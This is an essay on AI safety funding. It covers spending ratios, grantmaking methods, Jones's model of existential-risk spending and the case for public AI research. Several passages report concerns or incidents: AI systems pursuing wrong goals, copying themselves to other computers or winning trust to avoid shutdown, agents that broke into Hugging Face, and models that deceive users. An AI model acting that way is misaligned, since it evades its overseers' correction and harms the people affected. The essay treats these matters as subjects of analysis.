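People who think there is too little safety research often say that the world spends $1,000, or $10,000, on making AI more capable for each dollar it spends on making AI safe. Both figures can be roughly right because they are calculated from different spending totals.

One possible figure for safety spending in 2025 is the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered in a February call for technical safety research. Another is $180 million, which assumes that McAleese's 600 technical researchers each cost $300,000 in pay and expenses. By comparison, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which adds up company filings, puts that year's capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $376.1 billion. It also cites a total of $211 billion for private investment in AI companies worldwide.

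| Spending on AI, 2025 | Against $40 million for safety | Against $180 million for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by four companies, $376.1 billion | 9,400 to 1 | 2,100 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI companies, $211 billion | 5,300 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |

Inside Anthropic, by contrast, other research got about 16 times as much computing power as safety research in the week it measured.

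Both sums in the left-hand column include money that is not spent on capability research. The four companies' filings do not separate spending on AI from spending on other data centres, and many of the AI chips they buy will serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Private investors' money also goes to firms that sell AI tools to hospitals or build robots for warehouses, and a company may take several years to spend what it raises. The safety figures, by contrast, leave out some spending on safety research. The $40 million is one funder's budget for one call for proposals, and the $180 million includes salaries but hardly any of the computing power that safety researchers use inside large companies.

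The two numbers in Anthropic's 16 to 1 ratio are directly comparable because both measure research chips in one company in one week. It is the best of these ratios for studying how a leading developer sets its priorities. But Anthropic may be unusual because it has recruited many people who care about safety, and its ratio can't be assumed to hold for companies that publish nothing.

The large ratios also rise whenever total spending grows faster than safety spending, even if both are growing. AIAIAI.FYI puts the four companies' capital investment at $496.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 32 percent more than in all of 2025.

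### How foundations choose

Charitable foundations pay for much of the safety research that companies and governments don't. The largest over the past decade has been Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also gives to global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, so it needs some way to compare them.

It ranks causes by their scale, their tractability and their neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how readily extra effort solves part of it, and neglectedness is how little others are already doing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, showed how the three fit together:

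benefit per extra dollar = (benefit ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the return on the next dollar. Suppose that solving a problem would be worth $100 billion, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that each 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.01 percent of the problem. Another $1 million is a 1 percent increase, so it brings $10 million of benefit. If the world already spent $10 billion a year on an otherwise identical problem, the same $1 million would be a 0.01 percent increase and bring $100,000 of benefit.

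This method makes small fields look attractive, which is one reason these donors took up AI safety when few others would. But the calculation assumes, often wrongly, that a 1 percent increase in resources achieves as much in a small field as in a large one. A field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and its first researchers may get little done until there are enough of them to check one another's work. In AI safety, funders have to estimate tractability mostly by judgment, so two careful funders can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

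The Survival and Flourishing Fund applies marginal reasoning more literally. It distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and a few other donors. Each adviser estimates how much good a charity would do with its first grant and how quickly that value would decline as the grant grew. A computer program then divides an imaginary budget into small amounts, giving each one to the charity the adviser values most at that point. The advisers compare results and revise their estimates before the donors decide. In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million in grants, mostly for work on AI.

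Coefficient's own spending on AI safety has grown. McAleese estimated that it gave about $46 million in 2023, and in 2025 its call for technical research alone was worth almost as much. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, a charity that OpenAI brought in to help investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

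A count of philanthropic money can be much larger if it covers more years or more kinds of work. In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement that warns of human extinction from AI, published a map that puts the movement's funding at about $2.9 billion. Comparing such a total with a year of company research would require dividing it by year and separating research from campaigning, training courses and policy work.

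These funders may be short of good projects rather than money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, says there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder that advertises for founders has presumably found fewer good projects than it is willing to fund. If so, more money would do little until more people came forward, though generous funding is also one way to attract them.

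### Money tied to AI companies' shares

Philanthropic budgets may soon be far larger, because many people who own shares in AI companies intend to give them away. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that Berger compares this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has now done.

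Even if donors gave most of that money to hospitals, universities or other causes, a small share would greatly increase funding for safety research. One percent of Berger's $40 billion would give the field $400 million a year, ten times what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is the largest single case. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning protection against harms from AI, but did not say when it would spend the money or how much would go to each. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, on purposes that now also included jobs and community programmes. Only part of this is safety research, so counting the full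 $25 billion or $130 billion as safety funding would be a mistake.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety research rises and falls with the value of the companies whose technology it is meant to make safe. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Company staff and the OpenAI Foundation would have much less to give, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have also invested heavily in AI. One commenter relayed an estimate of a 10 percent chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher.

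Another commenter thought that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if one happened. That is plausible if share prices fall because AI has stopped improving, which would give researchers more time. But Chen also mentions a crash in which a government shuts Anthropic down in favour of another developer's AI. In that case AI could keep improving as fast as before, while the people trying to make it safe would have lost much of their funding.

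## The case that research on AI safety is far too small

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) proposed the best-known target for safety spending, a third of all AI research budgets. Its 25 authors include Bengio, Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Stuart Russell, who had complained in 2014 that hardly anyone did serious research on the dangers of AI. In 2025 the economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much a country should spend on reducing those dangers, and arrived at a sum far larger than that target.

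### A third of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues noted that companies were tripling their investment in training the most advanced models every year, and thought that AI might outperform people in many important kinds of work within that decade or the next. They expected great benefits, but also feared that criminals would misuse such systems and that developers would lose control of them. Developers train AI systems with rewards that rarely capture everything they want, so a system can learn to pursue the wrong goal. A capable one might then copy itself to other computers or win people's trust to avoid being stopped.

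They also argue that capability research won't solve these problems along the way. A company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power, but bigger models are harder to understand from the inside, and more capable ones are better at producing convincing false answers. Safety therefore needs direct work, which few people were doing. This gives them some hope, because a field that few have tried may still have room for progress, though they say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They also argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

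These are reasons to spend more, but they don't justify one-third in particular. That figure was chosen to make safety funding comparable to capability funding, without an estimate of what the last dollar would achieve. A company with a research budget of $3 billion would have to spend $1 billion on safety whether or not its researchers had enough good projects to use the money. The third also covers more than safety research usually does, including work on reducing bias and on reflecting the values of different populations, so Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is not directly comparable with it.

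### What a 1 percent risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), mainly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. Jones reasons that if AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount for Covid, so he turns to the value governments put on a life.

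US agencies value a life at about $10 million, based mostly on how much more employers must pay people to do dangerous jobs. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. A person can reasonably value safety at more than a year's income because it protects all their remaining years, perhaps 40 for an average American. If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the $100,000 over that time by paying about 5 percent of GDP a year.

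But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removes only a hundredth of it, the benefit is worth $1,000. Jones therefore needed a model that included how much the spending reduces the risk.

### Jones's model

The model has one person, who stands for everybody. This person divides today's income between consumption and reducing the risk of a single catastrophe at the end of the period. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life. More spending makes survival likelier but leaves less to live on now, and the best amount is the one at which the last dollar does equal good either way. Jones writes this condition as:

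s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, so 1 − s is the share consumed.
- η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- δ (delta) is the risk of catastrophe.
- v is the value today of the rest of a person's life, in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

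Jones first uses numbers he considers low. He sets η at 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. With δ at 1 percent and v at 180, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which makes s about 1.8 percent of GDP. The 180 comes from government practice and the 1 percent from a cautious reading of expert opinion, but Jones chose 0.01 for η only because it seemed plausible to him.

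The full model drops the fixed effectiveness, because the first dollar spent on a problem usually achieves more than the last. In its place Jones uses this formula for the risk that remains after spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and *a* determines how quickly spending removes that fraction. The first term is the risk that remains however much is spent. The second shrinks towards zero as spending grows, but by less with each extra dollar.

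In the baseline, the catastrophe would come in ten years, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. Jones gives no value to people who aren't yet born. Here is the share of GDP that he calculates the country should spend every year until the danger passes, first in the baseline and then with one assumption changed at a time:

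| Assumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The catastrophe would come in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

With US GDP at about $31 trillion, the baseline comes to $4.9 trillion a year. The paper became a chapter of a University of Chicago Press book, whose editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also put the baseline at around 16 percent of GDP in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

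Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. For example, the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the fraction of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which optimal spending was zero fell to 13 percent.

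The zeros occur when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones derives a rough test for this, which multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk, the removable fraction or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the right amount would be zero. So even in Jones's model, a terrible danger justifies spending only if it is also fairly likely and money can reduce it.

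### Years and decades

The annual percentages appear to be much too high, because the calculation mixes years with decades. In the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of GDP in each of ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk. But Jones also calculates that removing all of that risk would be worth only 60 percent of one year's GDP, so the spending would cost far more than it is worth.

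The model's value of life is ten times too high. Jones sets it at 180 years of consumption, but he treats the income of the whole ten-year period as a single unit, so a life should be worth 18 units, not 180. A simpler calculation supports this. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than the $85,000 spent.

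If the value of life is divided by ten to match the period, the product in Jones's test falls from 3 to 0.3, and the right amount of spending in the baseline is zero. Most of the 10 million simulations would probably give zero too. Higher risks still justify large spending after the correction. The right amount is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and 15.8 percent if the risk is 10 percent. The short calculation's 1.8 percent of GDP becomes a single payment, or 0.18 percent a year for ten years. That is still about $56 billion a year, roughly 300 times what the world's technical safety researchers cost in 2025.

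The short calculation and the full model give opposite answers for the same 1 percent risk because they treat small budgets differently. The short calculation keeps η at 0.01, so every doubling of the budget lowers the risk by about 0.7 percent of its size, however small the budget was. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion would save about 23,000 American lives on average, worth more than $200 billion. In the full model, it takes a year's GDP to remove a quarter of the risk, and the first billion dollars lowers the risk only slightly more than the thousandth billion. An extra $1 billion would save about 38 lives, worth $380 million. Jones had no data to choose between these assumptions and used the fixed η only as a rough guide, but the choice changes the value of the next billion dollars by a factor of about 600.

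Jones (2026) said in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that it was easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, on safety. In the full model's baseline, where the risk is 1 percent, that money would save about 3,800 American lives on average, worth $38 billion. The benefit would be $190 billion if the risk were 5 percent, and possibly far more if the first projects were much better than the later ones. So his claim may well be right, but only if the risk is higher than 1 percent or the research is better than the full model assumes.

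### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also price lives as US agencies do, but they apply the method to a list of projects with estimated costs. They wanted to show that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that it is especially important to make humanity's distant future go well. Longtermists often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that if those lives count fully, a government should demand almost any sacrifice from people today for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation, and voters would remove it from office.

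They therefore count only American lives, and consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates for each danger, they put the combined risk at 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over the next decade. Because some people would survive, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

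Shulman and Thornley's list includes new vaccines, monitoring of waste water for unknown germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays everything at the start, gets the benefit only after ten years and discounts it by 7 percent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of it would go to Americans who are already alive. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

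AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, so the list could pass the test even if the AI projects achieved nothing. The pandemic projects alone might justify their cost by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the AI projects need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000 to justify spending $10 billion. In Jones's baseline, however, the same money would lower it by just 1 in 900,000 or so.

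Shulman and Thornley base the 0.1 percentage points on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about the projects. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what people know about this one, and to consider whether the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. But people are bad at judging such small chances, and someone who finds 1 in 1,000 plausible might also accept 1 in 10,000. The benefit would then be about $65 billion, and the list would fail the cost-benefit test.

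### Whether people value survival that highly

Both calculations assume that the death of everyone is as bad as all the individual deaths added together. Judith Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment printed with Jones's chapter, examines what the United States pays to prevent a similar disaster. NASA has run a serious programme to deflect asteroids since 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier estimates, generously, that the programme has cost $3 billion and has lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1 in 83,000. That comes to about 4,000 lives saved on average, or $750,000 per life. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

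If Americans valued survival at a tenth of Jones's figure, the risk from AI would have to be ten times larger to justify the same spending. But asteroid budgets may also be too small. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so spending may be low because few people can judge whether a budget matches a risk of 1 in 83,000. Her estimate reflects what politicians have been willing to spend, which isn't necessarily what people would choose if they understood the odds. Chevalier still accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI.

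### Where the risk estimates come from

After the correction to Jones's model, a risk of 1 percent justifies no spending in the baseline and a risk of 5 percent justifies 8.3 percent of GDP. Estimates of the risk would have to be accurate enough to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk.

Jones relies mainly on a survey published in 2024 by Katja Grace and five colleagues, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 percent. Jones chose 1 percent as his baseline to be cautious. Shulman and Thornley use an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human-level AI within a century at 50 percent and the chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe at 20 percent, which gives a combined risk of 10 percent.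 Ord's numbers are one person's considered judgment, as is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a risk above 10 percent before 2070.

Danial Lashkari (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called Jones's paper "admirably bold" in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* but doubted the survey. Lashkari listed several known weaknesses in how people judge probabilities. They tend to overstate very small ones, they find vivid stories more likely than dull ones, and their answers depend on the wording of the question. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge the problem with wording. In an earlier survey of AI researchers, small changes in wording moved the answers by an implausible amount.

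Lashkari also quoted two critics of the survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who later mapped the funding of the AI safety movement, objected that people from that movement had paid for the survey, written its questions and analysed the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. He would rather see a careful analysis of particular risks than more questions about how much to worry. The sponsors' views may have affected which questions researchers saw, and perhaps who replied, but they don't make the answers wrong.

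Economists count only deaths when they put a value on the risk that researchers estimated. In a 2022 survey that Grace also worked on, the 5 percent median covered both human extinction and the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. People who lost control of their future to machines might still live long lives, and a value of $10 million per death avoided does not measure that loss. Lashkari similarly pointed out that Jones's model leaves out mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Including these harms would strengthen the case for spending, though much of the money might then go to impact research instead of safety research.

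Defenders of the estimates can reply that experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. Shulman and Thornley mention an August 2021 exercise in which forecasters predicted AI performance on four tests. By June 2022, results on two of the tests fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. This is a good reason to expect capable systems earlier than the surveys imply, but it is little evidence about whether those systems will be dangerous.

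Jones replies that precision isn't necessary. He told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that people don't need to be nearly certain of a catastrophe before they act, and that even a 1 percent risk would justify large sacrifices. A 1 percent risk is enough to justify cheap and effective measures, but it is too low in his full model once the units match.

Lashkari also suggested that a cautious planner who can't settle on one probability could plan for the worst plausible one, which would favour more spending. But a planner who is equally cautious about research must consider that it might achieve nothing, which would favour less. Lashkari noted too that the country in Jones's model decides only once, whereas people will learn more about the danger as they use AI. This makes research that measures the danger especially useful, since a government could begin with a moderate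 budget and change it as results came in. It would have to act on them quickly, though, and Bengio and colleagues fear that the warning could come too late.

### Whether the money would pay for research

The x in Jones's formula is anything that people give up to make a catastrophe less likely, not only spending on research. In the Covid comparison, most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up was business that never took place, and very little was spending on medical research. In a talk in August 2025, Jones asked which measures against AI risk would be effective, and suggested slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow systems for uses such as medicine.

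Lashkari questioned whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Jones treats the growth that AI brings as given and lets people buy safety on top of it, but Lashkari pointed out that most of the measures Bengio and colleagues propose would also affect AI development. For example, if a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, society loses the benefits of the model during the months when nobody can use it. Much of the spending in Jones's results could take the form of such losses, so his percentages can't serve as a target for research budgets.

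No research programme could sensibly absorb $4.9 trillion a year within a few years. At $300,000 per researcher, that would pay for about 16 million people, in a field that had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025. Even $100 billion would pay for more than 300,000. Some of the money could go to computing power, and AI agents could do some of the work, but $4.9 trillion is about 16 times all investment in AI, which Lashkari puts at about 1 percent of US GDP.

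In *I think we will be ok*, Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also doubts the danger, arguing that a superintelligent system would kill people only if it felt threatened by them, and that people have no reason to threaten something so useful. This second argument covers only one motive. Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that seek money, influence or control of computers as a means to some other goal, and such a system might harm people who had never thought of switching it off. Gans's first argument is a more serious problem for anyone who uses Jones's result to argue for more research grants. If research can't reduce the risk, Jones's calculation supports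 slowing AI down but gives no reason to expand safety teams.

Safety research might even make things worse, though in Jones's formula more spending always lowers the risk. Many people in the field accuse one another of increasing the danger, as a commenter pointed out on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000), a forum post about the paper. If a safety method also makes models easier to sell, for instance, the extra revenue may speed up capability research. Funders can partly avoid this by choosing work with little commercial value, such as testing whether models deceive their users.

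Most of these objections are weaker against the smaller budget that Shulman and Thornley propose, $10 billion over ten years. At $300,000 per researcher, $1 billion a year would fund about 3,300 people. A field of 600 could plausibly grow to that size over several years, and governments could pay for it without slowing AI down or giving up any noticeable share of GDP. The research would still have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, but if it did, the money would be well spent even if Gans is right that research can't remove most of the danger.

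## The case that public AI research is too small

Unlike the case for more safety research, the case for more public research does not depend on how dangerous AI is, and it can apply to capability, safety and impact research. Richard Nelson, in a 1959 article, and Kenneth Arrow, in a paper published in 1962, developed the argument when AI research had barely begun. Both were economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military. They concluded that companies do too little research, especially basic research, which seeks understanding rather than a particular product.

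### Why companies do too little research

A company can't predict what its research will find, and it can't buy insurance against failure, because an insured team would have less reason to succeed. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) argues that companies therefore avoid some risky projects that would benefit society. A large company can run many projects and use the profits from successful ones to cover the losses from the rest, but Arrow thought this only partly solved the problem.

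Research results are also hard to sell because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay. Patents help only partly. In a hypothetical example from Arrow, tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. The discoverer might charge manufacturers who use the metal, but a scientist who hears the news and tests related metals has also used the discovery, and no patent office could work out what that scientist owes.

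Even when a company can charge for information from its research, the price keeps some people from using it. Information costs almost nothing to pass on, so society would benefit most if it were free, but then no company would have a reason to pay for the research.

These problems are worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, should pay for more of it. He was less sure how much, but he thought the best anyone could do was probably to estimate the returns on past research and spend more if they exceeded the returns on other investments.

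Nelson's article added that a company gains more from basic research if it sells many kinds of product, since it can't know in advance which of them a discovery will help. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of this but corrected his assumption that basic scientists took little interest in practical uses. He had changed his mind after studying the transistor. A team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and explaining why led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to see computer science, too, as a field in which people often seek understanding in order to solve practical problems.

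AI fits the corrected version of Arrow's argument better than the original. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Companies used it in products almost at once. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) suggests why companies gave away such findings: publishing attracts good researchers, and a company with its own data and computers can profit from an idea that everyone can read. Arrow's argument therefore can't show by itself that companies do too little basic research on AI capabilities. It is more convincing for work that produces nothing to sell, such as a study of how AI affects schools.

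### What a dollar of research returns

Sixty years after Arrow, two economists made the kind of estimate he had hoped for. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start by imagining that the United States stops all research for a year and then carries on exactly where it left off. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who modelled spending on AI risk.) The country saves one year's research budget. But it reaches every later level of income a year late, so in each future year people are poorer by one year's growth. Comparing the loss with the saving gives:

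benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

- g is the yearly growth in income per person, about 1.8 percent in the United States.
- r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that people must wait for it. Jones and Summers use 5 percent.
- x ÷ y is the share of national income that goes to research and development, about 2.7 percent.

At a growth rate of 1.8 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, one year's growth, kept forever, is worth 36 percent of a year's income (0.018 ÷ 0.05 = 0.36). The research that produces this growth costs 2.7 percent of a year's income, so a dollar of research brings society $13.30 on average (0.36 ÷ 0.027 = 13.3).

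Jones and Summers then change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| The discount rate is 10 percent | $6.70 |
| Research takes 10 years to pay off | $8.10 |
| Research takes 20 years to pay off | $4.90 |
| New ideas also require the investment that US businesses make in new equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 percentage points a year | $18.10 |

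The strongest assumption is that research causes all growth in income per person. If half of that growth would have happened without research, for example because workers gradually find better ways to do their jobs, every figure in the table falls by half. After weighing corrections in both directions, Jones and Summers call $5 per dollar a conservative estimate.

That is still an average, and whether society spends too little depends on the return on the next dollar. Estimating that return required a model of how hard new ideas are to find, which gave between $3.70 and $11.40 per dollar. The lowest figure assumes that doubling the research effort would produce only 17 percent more innovation. If these estimates are roughly right, rich countries should do more research in general.

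It doesn't follow that they should do more AI research. Suppose that $5 of every $100 spent on research goes to AI, and that research returns $5 per dollar on average. If AI research returned nothing, the other fields would have to return $5.26 per dollar to produce that average. If AI research returned $20 per dollar, the others would have to return $4.21. National income and total research spending would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. The calculation also adds public and private research together, so it can't show which of them should grow, and it leaves out any danger that hasn't yet reduced people's incomes. Jones and Summers say that it leaves open which kinds of research are most fruitful.

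### How companies came to dominate AI research

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing role in a 2023 article in the journal *Science*. Thompson told MIT Sloan, the business school where he and Ahmed worked, that one might worry about academics being priced out of the field, and that this was in fact happening. A follow-up, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, gives these figures:

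| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an author from a company | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Standard AI tests on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In the life sciences, by comparison, companies hired between 30 and 40 percent of new PhDs over the same period. Computing power is a large part of the explanation. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of universities'. Academics' demand for AI chips from Canada's national computing service had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the service could meet only 20 percent of it.

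Companies still built over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. The report also finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, because developers increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the dataset. This weakens the reassurance that companies publish their basic research.

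The share of new AI PhDs who join companies may have begun to fall. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and according to Stanford HAI the additional graduates took jobs in academia. If companies had been hiring 70 of every 100 graduates, and still hired 70 when the total rose to 122, their share would have fallen to 57 percent. Some of those academic jobs are probably temporary, though, and the people in them may join companies later.

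These statistics show that companies dominate the building of large models, but that is only part of AI research, and a university that can't afford to train a rival to ChatGPT can still do a lot of valuable work. In 2020, 62 percent of papers at the leading conferences had no author from a company. Some useful models are also small enough for a university to build. Stanford HAI cites a genomics model that outperformed one nearly 200 times its size. It also notes that most large models for science come from collaborations between different kinds of institution.

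### Whether research topics have narrowed

Arrow also wanted public money in research because nobody knows at the start of an investigation which approach is best. He thought researchers should try many and drop the poor ones as evidence comes in. Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI researchers were giving up this variety too soon.

They took 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted in a large online archive by August 2020 and picked out those on AI. A program sorted the words in the papers' summaries into topics, by looking for words that tend to appear together. After removing vague topics, the researchers had about 560, and could describe each paper as a mixture of them. They then calculated diversity in three ways. One depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics, and another on how different the topics are. The third combines the two by adding up this product for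 every pair of topics:

share of papers on topic A × share of papers on topic B × distance between A and B

The distance between two topics is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one topic grows to 90 percent of the papers, diversity falls to 0.09, although researchers still study both.

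On the measures that include evenness, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers found uses for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). It stopped rising around 2017 and then stayed flat or perhaps fell slightly until 2020, so "narrowing" is a rather strong word for the result.

The difference between companies and everyone else was clearer. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of chips. They did less work on health, law and ethics, and methods other than deep learning. Company papers also received about twice as many citations, an average of 26 against 14, and a gap remained after adjusting for topic and year. Companies might therefore influence what academics study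 without writing most of the papers.

However, Klinger and colleagues didn't show that companies caused the change. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research in their data, alongside Google and Microsoft. Companies may have influenced these universities, which work closely with them, but university and company researchers may also have chosen the same method because it worked best.

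Later studies suggest that topics have continued to converge. The five most popular topics at the main conference on language research account for a steadily growing share of papers, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers were becoming more alike as the field gathered around deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers were not. But AI companies may not be the whole explanation. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) compared the topics within each paper, rather than comparing papers, and found those topics growing closer together in medicine and physics as well as in computer science.

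Convergence on deep learning isn't necessarily a mistake. Klinger and colleagues worried that deep learning handled unfamiliar situations badly, but it has improved enormously since they wrote. They also concede that some variety may be useless, if it comes from academics who lack the skills or computers to use better methods. The argument for variety is that it works like insurance. If deep learning reaches a limit, someone will need to have worked on the alternatives, just as public money supported research on neural networks when they were unpopular.

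Governments find it hard to fund neglected ideas in AI. Klinger and colleagues point out that governments, too, like to back whatever looks most promising today, especially when they think they are racing other countries. Officials know less than the applicants about which neglected ideas are good, and their budgets are small compared with those of the technology companies.

### What public researchers can do that companies don't

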